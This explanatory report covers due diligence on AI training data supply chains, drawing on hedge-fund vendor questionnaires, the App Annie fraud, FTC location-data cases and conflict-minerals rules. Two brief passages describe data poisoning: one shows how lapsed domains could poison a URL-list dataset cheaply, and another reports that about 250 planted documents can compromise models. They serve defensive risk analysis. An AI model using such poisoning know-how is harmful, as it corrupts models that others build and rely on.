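# Due diligence on AI training data: lessons from hedge funds, scraping cases and conflict minerals

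## What a training data supply chain is and where it goes wrong

AI developers train large language models and image generators on web pages, books, software code, photographs, conversations, and text that people write for the purpose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that EU rules require, puts the text used to train its model Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens (short chunks of text, often a few characters long) and the images at more than a billion. No developer produces that much data itself, so developers collect, buy, commission and download it. The people and firms that handle the data before it reaches the developer make up the training data supply chain.

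*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the receiver is downstream. For data, upstream means nearer to the original source and downstream means nearer to the trained model and its users. The paper's map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, but it leaves out private deals, which make up much of the trade in training data.

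Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it, and on what terms. Due diligence means the enquiries a buyer makes, before and during a purchase, to find defects and decide what to do about them. Anthropic states in *How do you use personal data in model training* that it undertakes due diligence on the data it licenses. The phrase can cover anything from a form that a salesperson fills in to an auditor's visit, so the useful question is which enquiries would find defects.

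### One article, from author to model

A freelance reporter writes an article for a regional newspaper, which publishes it on its website beside an agency photograph. The reporter, the newspaper and the agency may all hold rights in that page. The newspaper can also forbid copying in its terms of use, put the article behind a login, and use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. A technical barrier such as the login is called an access control. An opt-out is a rights holder's statement, ideally machine-readable, that nobody may train on a work.

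A program then scrapes the page, which means it collects the data automatically. Many organisations scrape websites. Common Crawl publishes an archive of billions of web pages that anyone can download, while commercial scrapers sell what they collect. The trade publication Digiday reported in May 2026 that the media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein had identified 21 commercial scrapers, while TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots for publishers, listed nearly 40. One large publisher described itself as "being harvested by an ecosystem", according to Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*.

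From here the article travels along several routes. Google's C4 and the French institute Inria's OSCAR are filtered versions of Common Crawl (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025, *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing*). Other collections contain only a list of web addresses. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) therefore separates aggregators, who define a collection without necessarily storing it, from hosts, who store the data and may not know it is in a dataset. The newspaper is a host. If it closes and its domain name lapses, whoever buys the domain decides what later users of the list download from its addresses. The US National Security Agency (2025), writing with other American agencies and their British, Australian and New Zealand counterparts, estimated that poisoning one such collection this way could cost as little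 as 60 dollars.

A data vendor may also get the article from a scraper or another vendor, in bulk with millions of others. The vendor sorts the material, perhaps has subcontractors label it, and sells the package. Or somebody uploads a copy to a dataset hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish datasets and models for others to reuse. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face carry no recognisable licence tag.

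The developer can end up with several copies of the same article, from Common Crawl, a vendor's package, a download from a hub, and its own crawler. Its engineers filter the material and remove duplicates, then convert the rest into tokens and train on it. Anthropic describes roughly this sequence in its notice on model training. If the engineers keep one copy and discard the records of the others, nobody can later tell whether the article also arrived under a licence. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next token better. After that, nobody can look up the article in the model as a separate item.

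### What the developer can see, and whose word it takes

Licensed data comes with a contract in which a publisher, platform or agent grants permission, usually for money, as Reddit did when it sold its users' posts to Google. The developer sees the contract, the other party and the files. It does not normally see earlier contracts, such as a newspaper's agreement with its freelancer, so it takes the licensor's word that the licensor had the right to sell. If the seller is a broker, the developer takes the broker's word about somebody else's rights. Anthropic's summary lists licences from rights holders or their representatives separately from private datasets from other third parties, and describes the latter only as "covering diverse domains and content types".

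Commissioned data is material that people produce to order: model answers, ratings, labels, worked problems. Anthropic's list of sources for its Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, includes data-labelling services and paid contractors. The developer sees its instructions and the finished items, but seldom what the worker copied from. Vendors know the risk. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked list that told workers which sites they could and could not use. The legal research startup Ross Intelligence lost to Thomson Reuters in a dispute over material that a contractor had prepared for it from Westlaw's legal summaries. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the appeal court stressed the case did not concern generative AI. Developers see even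 less further up the chain. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, describes intermediary firms standing between the large developers and the data workers, while the developers' price pressure and tight deadlines shape the work.

How much a developer can verify about scraped data depends on who did the scraping. A developer that runs its own crawler can log each page's address, the time of collection, the contents of robots.txt that day and whether the page required a login. It cannot log whether the website had the right to publish the page. A developer that buys scraped data has none of these logs unless the vendor provides them, and must trust the vendor about its methods. That trust is not always justified. Goldstein told Digiday that some scraping vendors openly advertised their ability to evade detection by websites' security systems.

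A developer that downloads open data has no counterparty, although this kind of data looks the most transparent because anyone can search the files. The developer relies on the licence label given by whoever uploaded the dataset, and that person may have had no rights to pass on. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, includes only sources where the researchers were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They rejected several well-known sources on this basis, including YouTube Commons, and still warned that unlicensed material may have got through.

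*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) adds two more types: first-party data, such as posts by a company's own users, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. The developer is often its own supplier for these types and should hold the records. Synthetic data can still hide an upstream problem, because the model that generated it may have been trained on unlicensed text. The Common Pile excluded machine-generated text for that reason.

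### Three kinds of defect

The first defect is **missing rights**, meaning that nobody along the chain obtained permission that covers the use. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under the permissive MIT software licence, although the books' rights holders had granted no permission. Jewitt and colleagues treat it as a case of licence laundering, in which people lose or replace a dataset's licence terms as they pass it on, so that the final label suggests more freedom than the source allowed. Of the 232,270 chains they traced from dataset through model to application, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence, and where no licence exists, the rights holder keeps all rights.

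**Unlawful collection** means gathering data by a method that breaks the law or a contract. Getting around an access control can do so even if the content behind it is free for anyone to use, and a developer that later buys a licence to the content does not excuse the collector. News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, accuses the search company Brave of "covert scraping" and of reselling its articles to AI companies (Stempel, 2026, Reuters). *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026) adds the allegation that Brave masked its crawlers so that publishers could not detect or block them. Brave had gone to court first, asking for a declaration that its practices were legal. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* covers similar accusations made later in 2026 by the New York Times and a group of regional papers. A developer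 that bought such articles would see ordinary text files with no trace of how the crawler behaved.

**Harmful or false content** is a defect in the data itself. In 2025 Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 items as possible child sexual abuse material. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that human review confirmed 4,376 of them and that the other 99.60% were false alarms. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), child safety officials had complained that the company gave no information about where the material came from, which could hinder investigators. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed items "where available".

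Some harmful content is planted deliberately, a practice called data poisoning, to make the trained model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. An inspector who samples a few thousand documents at random from a web-scale collection would almost certainly miss 250.

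These defects need different checks. A scan for abusive images will not show whether a photographer consented, and text can be poisoned even when every contract behind it is in order.

### Why the checks belong before training

Food manufacturers deal with a similar problem through batch numbers. Sheh and Geappen describe how a company that finds a contaminated ingredient can work out which products contain it, recall them, and alert the supplier, who then alerts its other customers. A trained model has no equivalent of batches, because training spreads the effect of each document over billions of weights that also carry the effects of all the others. The finished model does not consult the original files, so if the developer deletes the newspaper article from its storage, the model's behavior does not change.

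Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular documents from a model after training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for procedures that meet a strict test. Unlearning is exact if the procedure gives the same distribution of possible models as training from scratch without those documents. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Looser versions allow a stated distance between the two distributions.

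Yoon and colleagues consider exact unlearning rarely attainable for large models. They argue that much published unlearning work only stops a model from giving certain answers, and that a paraphrase, a question in another language or a little further training is often enough to bring the content back. They also raise the harder case of a developer that trained on somebody else's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model could stop reproducing those solutions and still keep some of the general mathematical skill it gained from them.

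Retraining a model without the documents removes them, but this is computationally infeasible in most cases, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests on a model cannot establish removal from the surrounding system's stored memory, search indexes and later updates. A payment can settle a legal claim, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, but it does not change the model's weights.

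Before training, a developer can use a very crude filter because it can tolerate losing some harmless data. Amazon removed everything its scanner flagged, discarding more than a million harmless images and videos out of what it describes as billions of scanned items. After training, even one well-founded complaint may leave the developer choosing between an expensive retraining run and a suppression method that may fail.

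### Three precedents

Hedge funds faced the problem of second-hand data before AI developers did. They buy alternative data, which is information about companies from outside their own accounts and filings, such as app usage or card spending, from vendors who got it from somebody else. A fund that trades on material non-public information (MNPI), meaning information that is not widely known and could affect an investor's decision to trade, risks an insider trading case. Funds therefore send vendors a due diligence questionnaire (DDQ), a standard list of questions to answer in writing before a sale. Funds are in much the same position as AI developers. Both see a finished file, and their legal exposure depends on promises the vendor made to people they have never met. Vendors can lie, as the app-data company App Annie did to its customers. The scraping vendors in Goldstein's report sell to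 both finance companies and model developers. Unlike AI developers, funds can simply stop using a bad dataset.

The rulings on scraping concern a method that developers use to collect training data, so applying them requires no analogy. For more than two decades, American judges have decided whether a collector who ignores a website's terms or gets past a login has broken a contract, a computer misuse statute or copyright law. A developer can learn from these rulings which facts about a crawl are worth recording. They are less useful to a developer that only bought the scraped data, because most of the disputes were between a website and the collector.

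Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo financed themselves from mines, so a 2010 US law required listed companies, including makers of electronics, cars and jewellery, to investigate and report the origin of the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. Ore passes from miners through traders and exporters to smelters, which melt together material from many places, making it hard to tell which mine the metal came from. Training similarly combines many documents into a model that doesn't readily reveal its sources. For metals, the industry responded by concentrating its checks on the smelters, a chokepoint where a few firms handle most of the goods and checking is cheapest. It also put numbered tags on bags of ore before they reached the smelters.

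The main difference between the mineral and data trades is that people can copy data without limit. If a mine sells more ore than it can dig, some of that ore must come from elsewhere. But a vendor can sell the same file a thousand times, and a pirated copy of a book may match a purchased one byte for byte, so neither the quantity sold nor the file itself necessarily reveals a problem. Copying also spreads mistakes. Jewitt and colleagues found that ImageNet-1K, an image dataset with no declared licence, had been used in 243 models, which were in turn used in 1,709 applications. Controls at any one hub are also less effective, because a file removed there can reappear on another. When a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3 in 2023, the copies that people had already downloaded remained.

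A smelter uses up its ore, but a developer can keep an exact copy of every file it buys, along with a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and run new checks on it years later.

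## What hedge funds ask data vendors, and how one vendor deceived them

A hedge fund that buys data has to find out how the vendor got it, because the same number can carry very different legal risks depending on its source. One fund might forecast a retailer's quarterly sales by counting cars in satellite photographs of its car parks, while another buys the same figure from somebody who copied it from the retailer's internal accounts. American law allows investors to know more than the market, but it forbids trading on material non-public information (MNPI) that someone obtained by deception or in breach of a duty, which lawyers call misappropriated information.

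### Why funds have to ask

A fund that trades on misappropriated data risks a case under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to prove a breach of duty or a deception, and that the defendant had the required state of mind, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *SEC Division of Examinations (Finally) Speaks on Alternative Data* (2022). A fund would therefore have a defence if its vendor had fooled it completely, but would be in a weaker position if it had suspected something and kept buying.

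Fund managers also have a duty that applies before anybody trades. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires every investment adviser to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies against the misuse of MNPI. An adviser can breach this duty by having no adequate policy, even if it never received inside information.

SEC examiners inspect advisers and send them private letters about the problems they find. In April 2022 they published some of their findings in a risk alert. The SEC's *Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance Issues* (2022), the notice announcing the alert, lists lapses under Section 204A and a related ethics rule among the most common that its examiners see.

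In the passage on alternative data, which Akin Gump quotes in part, the examiners reported that some advisers checked vendors ad hoc and kept poor records. Some had no policy for assessing the data, even after they noticed a red flag about its source. Others had a policy but applied it to only some of their vendors, or checked vendors when they signed up but had no system for deciding when to check again. The examiners also wrote that alternative data "does not necessarily contain MNPI", from which Akin Gump infers that they think it sometimes could.

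### The FISD questionnaire, part by part

A vendor with fifty fund customers could face fifty different sets of questions. In 2019 FISD, a trade association for firms that sell and use financial data, set up a council to standardise the questions, among other things, and a working group led by buyers drafted the forms. Using them is voluntary, according to FISD's *Alternative Data Council* page. The hedge fund trade body AIMA has its own questionnaire. In *Launch of the Alternative Data DDQ*, AIMA suggested that a manager could make the vendor responsible for supplying the information. Most of these forms work that way in practice, with the seller filling them in and the buyer reading them.

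The 2024 version of FISD's *Data Provider Due Diligence Questionnaire* begins by listing the kinds of information that fund managers do not want: material non-public information (MNPI); anything confidential or that the vendor may not disclose; anything obtained by deception, illegally or in breach of a duty; and personal information. Personal information has little to do with insider trading. Funds avoid it because they want to forecast companies' results, and customers' names mostly add privacy risk.

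FISD defines "Data" as the product for sale and, where appropriate, any information that went into it directly or indirectly. A broker that states its data contains no MNPI is therefore making that claim about its suppliers' material too. But the instructions ask only for what the vendor believes to be true after a reasonable investigation, so a broker whose supplier lied to it can give a wrong answer in good faith.

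**Documents.** The vendor sends a description of the product, a list of its fields and a sample of fewer than 100 rows, all more than three months old. The age limit presumably lets a compliance officer inspect the data without giving the fund anything it could trade on. If the vendor bought the data, it attaches the contract terms that show its right to resell the data or make new products from it. If it collected the data from people or their devices, it attaches the consent wording. The vendor may black out parts of its contracts to keep confidentiality promises, so the buyer cannot check those parts.

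**The company.** The vendor names at least two people who reviewed the answers and gives their jobs. If it has a legal or compliance department, at least one reviewer should come from there. It also discloses whether employees may invest based on the data, and whether it tracks how well the data would have predicted share prices. Later questions cover its in-house lawyers, outside counsel and written policies on material non-public information, personal data and supplier checks.

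**Origin and suppliers.** One question is "Who provides the underlying information contained in the Data?" The vendor ticks its collection methods on a list that includes web scraping, phone apps, satellites and people counting cars. It then describes what it did to confirm that its sources had the legal right to supply the information, and any other checks it made on them. FISD also asks about dependencies that could cut off the supply, such as an upstream licence about to expire.

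**Inside information.** Hedge funds ask vendors whether their data contains or derives from material non-public information (MNPI), and whether anything the company does exposes it to MNPI, even if the product contains none. They also ask whether the vendor has used "reasonable best efforts" to exclude data obtained through breach of contract or deception.

The vendor lists any cease and desist order, lawsuit, subpoena or official investigation over its data practices in the past five years. It answers the same question about its suppliers, but only to the best of its knowledge, so a vendor that has never checked them can truthfully tick "None of the above".

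Four appendices apply only to vendors whose earlier answers trigger them. The one on personal data covers notice, consent and anonymisation, with requests for evidence of notice and consent. The one on mobile devices covers browsing histories, location data, and compliance with Apple's and Android's rules for developers.

The scraping appendix is the most demanding. A vendor must answer questions about its own practices and those of every outside firm that helps it collect web data, and it cannot plead ignorance. It states whether it collects from pages that robots.txt disallows, whether it uses proxies (intermediary computers that hide where a request comes from), and whether the websites can identify and contact it. Another question begins "Does the Company perform any analysis of the terms and conditions", and a vendor that ticks yes has to describe the analysis. The vendor also discloses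 whether it goes past a login, a tick-box or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. American courts do not treat all these acts alike, but a buyer with the answers can at least take them to a lawyer.

The appendix on generative AI applies to a vendor that uses a tool such as ChatGPT to produce its data. The vendor names the tool and states whether it feeds in confidential or copyrighted material. It also describes how the developer trained the tool, where the training data came from, and what checks anyone made that the data's providers had the right to supply it. Few vendors can know these details about training. For example, a vendor that relied on Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 could report that some of the training text came from private third-party datasets, but it could not name the sellers.

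In May 2026 the same council issued FISD's *Expert Network Research Provider Due Diligence Questionnaire*, for firms that recruit industry specialists to talk to investors. Its questions are harder to answer with general reassurances. The firm gives the share of prospective experts it rejects and the usual reasons, explains how it confirms that a self-described customer of a company really is one, and gives examples of experts it has removed. It also reports how many possible MNPI violations it has investigated in five years and summarises any outside audit. Someone must sign a certification that the answers are true and that the customer will rely on them, whereas the 2024 data form names reviewers but has no signature.

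### How App Annie deceived its customers

App Annie sold estimates of how often people downloaded and used particular mobile apps, and how much money the apps made. The SEC investigated the company, and its *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021) describes what happened between late 2014 and mid-2018. The company and Schmitt, its co-founder and chief executive at the time, settled without admitting or denying the findings.

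App Annie gave app makers a free tool called Connect that showed how their own apps were performing. In exchange, they handed over the login details of their app store accounts, which gave App Annie access to their confidential revenue and download figures. It advertised that it had access to such figures for more than a million apps. Schmitt understood that companies would not sign up unless App Annie promised to keep their figures from third parties, so the terms of service limited how it could use them. They said that a statistical model would estimate performance "from aggregated pools of information" and that nobody would be able to identify one company's data in the result.

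More than 100 trading firms paid for the estimates, and Schmitt charged them more than other subscribers. App Annie told them that its model produced the estimates, that the app makers had consented, that it regularly reviewed its legal compliance, and that it kept public companies' Connect data out of the model. It repeated such assurances at meetings and conferences and in its answers to the firms' due diligence questionnaires.

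Behind the scenes, engineers in Beijing were looking up the true confidential figures and moving the model's estimates closer to them by hand, concentrating on the apps that mattered most to the highest-paying subscribers. They kept no record of which estimates they changed. Customers still complained about accuracy, and some left for competitors. In 2016 the chief data scientist proposed rebuilding the model. Schmitt thought this too slow and too expensive, and around October he approved an automatic step called "error-halving" instead.

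Error-halving worked like this. Suppose the model put an app at 1.4 million downloads and the app maker's account showed 1 million. If the gap was larger than a threshold percentage that Schmitt had approved, the software cut it in half, and subscribers received 1.2 million. The published figure was then the average of the model's estimate and the confidential truth:

published = (model estimate + actual figure) / 2

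Half of such a number was the app maker's actual figure, which it had been told nobody outside would see. A fund that could somehow reproduce the model's estimate could have calculated that figure. The chief data scientist refused to help, arguing that any improvement should come from the model itself. The engineers went ahead without the data science team and phased the step in between March and June 2017, slowly enough that subscribers would not notice.

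App Annie also failed to keep its promise about public companies. Schmitt had agreed to an internal policy of excluding some of their data, but nobody wrote it down until April 2017. The written policy excluded only the revenue figures of public companies that earned more than 5% of their total revenue through apps. All download and usage figures still went into the model. App Annie stopped altering its estimates and excluded public companies' data in June 2018, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Schmitt resigned as chief executive around the same time.

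The SEC (2021) called the settlement its first enforcement action against an alternative data provider for securities fraud. App Annie paid $10 million and Schmitt $300,000, and the SEC barred Schmitt from serving as an officer or director of a public company for three years. Rule 10b-5 covers deception "in connection with" the purchase or sale of securities, and App Annie itself had not traded. The SEC reasoned that the requirement was met because App Annie had encouraged its customers to trade on the estimates, and they had done so. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce tweeted that this stretched the requirement too far, according to the law firm Davis Polk's account on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Davis Polk Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Against Alternative Data Provider*.

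### Which questions would have caught it

The questions that address the fraud most directly would not have exposed it. App Annie would have said no if asked whether its data contained MNPI, and it did give false assurances of this kind. It also claimed to have the internal controls that a buyer would ask about. Its legal history was clean because no regulator had yet brought a case. The 2024 form would have brought up its contract with app makers, but that contract was public on its website and looked reassuring, because the breach was in what the engineers did afterwards.

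The two named reviewers would probably not have helped either. Schmitt and the engineers hid the alterations from other executives and from the sales and marketing staff who dealt with customers, so even a conscientious compliance officer could have approved the false answers. Some employees had heard of a quality assurance step but did not know what it involved.

A request for the policy itself would have been more dangerous for App Annie. Before April 2017 there was no such document. After that date the document contradicted the sales pitch, because it showed that public companies' download figures were still going into the model. Schmitt could have had somebody forge a better one, but that would have taken more accomplices than a reassuring sentence and left evidence. On the FISD form, a vendor only ticks a box to confirm that it has written policies and types a description of them. The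 law firm Debevoise, in its *Recent SEC Enforcement Action against App Annie Signals Continuing Focus* (2021), advised buyers to obtain copies of vendors' policies and contracts, and to document any follow-up.

The question about exposure to MNPI would also have been hard to evade, because App Annie boasted of its access to confidential figures. An honest yes does not prove wrongdoing, but it gives the buyer reason to ask who can open the raw figures and who can change an estimate after the model has produced it. The 2024 form does not require an answer to the second question. A buyer could have put it to the chief data scientist, who had refused to build error-halving, though no one can know what the answer would have been. A call with the technical staff at least reaches people whom the questionnaire usually does not.

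App Annie's claims about its accuracy were another clue. It told prospective customers that 80% to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps fell within 20% of the actual figures. Subscribers took this as a reason to buy, but they might also have asked how App Annie knew the actual figures and what else it was doing with them.

Written answers are useful even when they are false, because a written lie is much easier to prove than a spoken one. The SEC counted App Annie's replies to questionnaires among the occasions on which it misled its customers. The agency charged no securities firm, as the law firm Sidley pointed out in its *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2021), but it is unclear whether the questionnaires had anything to do with that. The investigation drew on the SEC's own examinations, which gave it information that no subscriber had.

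### When the answers are bad and the buyer carries on

App Annie's customers received reassuring but false answers. Gravy Analytics, a Virginia company that sold location data from mobile phones, used data despite receiving answers that suggested problems, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The company bought all its data from suppliers, some of whom had bought it from other suppliers, and claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from around a billion devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sold the data to government customers.

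Gravy Analytics knew that it needed phone users' consent and had a questionnaire for its suppliers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc*, describes some of the replies. One supplier, asked what consumers had to agree to, explained only what it required of Europeans. Another wrote that its apps collected consent "[w]herever applicable regulatory rules dictate", without saying where that was. A third obtained consent to pass data to named third parties, and Gravy Analytics knew it was not one of them. Some suppliers refused to show any sample notices. One supplier that did send a sample provided a screen from an app that asked for people's location so they could find nearby shops and earn cash back. The screen did not mention selling the data to data brokers. The FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics kept using data from all of these suppliers.

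Gravy Analytics neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. The FTC (2025) finalised its order in January 2025. The order requires the company to run a supplier assessment programme to confirm consent, and forbids it to misstate how far it reviews its suppliers' consent practices. The company must also delete its old location data, and any products it developed from that data, unless it can show consent or make the data harmless. A similar order against an AI developer could require it to delete the trained model as well as the training data.

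In December 2024, the FTC announced cases against Gravy Analytics and another location broker, Mobilewalla, on the same day. Mobilewalla had vetted its suppliers too lightly to find out much. The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes how the company typically sent a new supplier a questionnaire and read the privacy notices of three to five of the apps that provided the supplier's data, although some suppliers got data from thousands. Mobilewalla never checked later whether the notices had changed.

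That check is weak. Suppose one in ten of a supplier's apps lacks a proper consent notice, and Mobilewalla picks five at random. The chance that all five are in order is about 59% (0.9⁵), so the check would miss the problem more often than not. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad app, Mobilewalla would need to check 29 apps, or 299 if only one in a hundred were bad. These figures assume a random sample, and a supplier that chooses its own examples will choose good ones.

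The FTC's proposed order required Mobilewalla to assess every supplier within 30 days of signing a data-sharing agreement, keep records of the responses and stop using location data for which people had not consented. The proposed terms in the agency's case against the broker Kochava also included a supplier assessment programme, the National Law Review reported. The FTC finalised that case in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC, Like States, Worried About Data Broker Activities* (2026).

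### Vague guidance, small firms and missing case law

In an undated article for Bloomberg Law, two lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, which advises funds on alternative data, and the data scientist Steve Cannon argue that the SEC has added to the burden of compliance by being vague. In their view, the 2022 alert gives the impression that a fund should investigate every vendor equally thoroughly and monitor it continuously, whatever the risk of receiving MNPI. Large firms can afford this, so they set the standard. Smaller firms then have to match it to satisfy examiners, buy only from well-known vendors, or give up on alternative data, and new vendors lose customers as a result. The article predicts that the SEC may punish small firms that never received inside information for spending too little on compliance.

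The statute itself is more flexible than that. Section 204A requires policies that are reasonable "taking into consideration the nature of such investment adviser's business", so a small fund that buys two datasets need not copy a large one that buys two hundred. Sidley read the law the same way in 2021, writing that "[n]o one size fits all" and that procedures should fit how the firm uses the data. Much of what the examiners criticised was also easy to fix, since a firm doesn't need a large department to write down what it did and decide in advance when to review a vendor again. The industry's forms are also less uniform than the complaint implies. The FISD appendices apply only where relevant, and FISD offers a shorter questionnaire for trial data.

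The complaint still has some merit. The examiners faulted advisers for not applying their due diligence process to all sources of alternative data, and a cautious compliance officer could easily read this as an instruction to check a weather dataset as thoroughly as a file of card transactions. The FISD form has no scoring and doesn't indicate which answers should stop a purchase, so a fund can collect forty pages and be no closer to a decision. It would be better to ask every vendor a few basic questions and save the contracts, calls and repeat checks for those whose data could do real harm.

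There is little evidence on how heavy the compliance burden is. Lowenstein Sandler's *Alternative Data Poised for More Growth in the Age of AI* (2025) surveyed 103 investment professionals, and a third named the growing burden as a major concern. But 67% said they used alternative data, up from 62% a year earlier, so compliance does not appear to be stopping the market from growing. The survey can't settle the argument about small hedge funds, because 95% of the respondents worked in private equity and only 2% in hedge funds.

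A Bloomberg Law article noted that no case law directly addressed how the securities laws apply to alternative data. App Annie settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's theory or Peirce's objection to it. Funds therefore don't know how much a completed questionnaire would protect them if the answers were false, or how bad an answer has to be before a court would expect them to turn down the vendor. In practice, they base their checks on what examiners criticise and what their competitors do.

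### What carries over to training data

Section 204A, which the SEC enforces, applies to investment advisers, so it doesn't require an AI developer buying the same dataset to ask anything. Most of the questions are still worth asking, because missing consent and unauthorised resale are problems for both kinds of buyer.

| What FISD asks vendors | Use to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Right to resell, with contract terms | Essential, but the terms must also allow model training |
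| Vendor's checks on its suppliers | Carries over unchanged |
| Lawsuits and official enquiries in five years | Carries over; ask about copyright complaints by name |
| Scraping methods | Carries over almost unchanged; add crawl dates and opt-outs |
| Notice and consent for personal data | Carries over; the notice should mention AI training |
| Use of generative AI | Carries over; ask which model wrote which items |
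| Sample of fewer than 100 rows | Shows the format, but is far too small to reveal rare defects |
| MNPI, staff trading, simultaneous delivery | Drop, but keep the questions on confidentiality |

Questions about material nonpublic information (MNPI) don't apply to AI developers, because insider trading law concerns people who trade. A developer that finds an unpublished earnings figure in its training text has not profited illegally from it. The confidentiality questions still apply, because whoever passed the figure on may have broken a promise and the company it belongs to may object. Simultaneous delivery matters to funds because a customer who gets the data an hour early can trade first, but developers don't have that problem.

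AI developers need a different approach to personal information. A fund can refuse it outright, as FISD's opening list does, and lose little. A developer that refused every text containing a person's name would have no newspapers, no biographies and hardly any web pages. Developers therefore have to decide which personal data to accept and on what basis. The FISD form offers no guidance on this because it was written mostly to keep such data out.

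For commissioned data, the expert-network questionnaire is the better model. A data-labelling company that pays doctors or programmers to write worked answers resembles a firm that rents out industry specialists by the hour. Both depend on people whose qualifications the customer cannot see, and who may repeat confidential material from an employer. A developer can usefully ask a labelling company how it confirms that a doctor is a doctor, what share of applicants it turns away, and whom it has dropped and why. If the company has never rejected anyone, that contradicts any claim of strict vetting.

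A developer has to add questions to either form, because both omit some of the things it most needs to know. A right to resell data to investors does not imply a right to let a customer train on it, and FISD's main questions do not distinguish between the two. Funds also do not ask their vendors whether their books came from a pirate library, whether they screened their images for abusive material, or whether they can say where each file came from.

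The SEC's examiners want funds to repeat their checks as vendors change their methods, and a fund that finds a problem in the third year can cancel the subscription. A developer can cancel too, but the models it has already trained keep the effect of the earlier deliveries. A developer therefore has more reason than a fund to resolve doubts about a vendor's answers before using the first file, and to check each later delivery before training on it.

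Some scraping vendors sell to both finance companies and AI developers, so a vendor may already have a completed FISD questionnaire on file. A developer can save time by asking for it, checking its date, and comparing it with what the vendor's sales staff say now. If the vendor told a hedge fund that it never goes past a login but offers an AI company articles from behind one, the developer can ask it to explain the discrepancy.

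## Permission at every link: contracts, subcontractors and licence labels

A vendor's answers to a questionnaire describe its rights in the data, but those rights come from agreements with whoever supplied it. Finance lawyers therefore check those agreements too. Peter Greene, a partner at Lowenstein Sandler, told de Cordova (2020) in *Key Compliance Considerations for Fund Managers Using Alternative Data* that a fund should make sure "there is permission at every link in the chain", from the person who created the data to the fund that buys it. For card data the chain starts with the cardholder, and for location data it starts with whoever carries the phone.

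To win an American insider trading case, the government has to show that the information was material, that it was not public, and that somebody misappropriated it or breached a duty in passing it on. Greene thinks the government can usually show materiality for any dataset a fund has bought, because the fund paid good money for it. Except with scraped web data, it can also show that the data wasn't public, because nobody pays for what is freely available. The fund's defence therefore depends on how the vendor got the data, and it needs an unbroken series of permissions. Greene understands from a colleague that British law has no misappropriation element, so a case there would depend on whether the data was public, and a dataset that anyone can buy probably is.

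An AI developer needs the same chain because a seller can't license rights it doesn't hold, and a developer that copies a work without permission can infringe copyright even if it believed the seller. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that trained its search engine on material derived from Westlaw, raised innocent infringement as a defence. The trial judge rejected that defence and several others, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

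Suppose a columnist lets a newspaper publish her articles in print and online. The newspaper licenses its archive to an aggregator for search and media monitoring, and the aggregator sells it to a developer "for any purpose, including model training". But the newspaper never gave the aggregator training rights, and may not have had them itself. The developer can safely do only what every agreement in the chain allows, which here does not include training. Likewise, if the newspaper's licence to the aggregator expires next year, the aggregator can't grant the developer a permanent one.

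### The clauses, and where each one gives out

A buyer usually cannot sign a contract with everyone in the chain, so it tries to make its contract with the vendor cover the rest.

The most basic clause is a warranty of rights, in which the vendor promises that it may sell the data for the buyer's purpose. If the promise is false, the buyer can sue for breach without proving that the vendor lied. A vendor might promise that it has the right to license the data for training machine learning models, or only that it isn't aware of any problem with its rights. If a supplier further up forged the consent forms without the vendor's knowledge, the vendor has broken the first promise but not the second, and a buyer who accepted the second bears the loss. Lowenstein Sandler, in advice to vendors who sell data and AI systems to investment firms, recommends "firm representations and warranties" about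 provenance. But it describes their purpose as confirming that the vendor "is not aware of any material issues", which is the weaker promise. A careful buyer would ask for the stronger one. Whichever promise the vendor makes, the columnist in the example has signed nothing with the developer and can still sue it.

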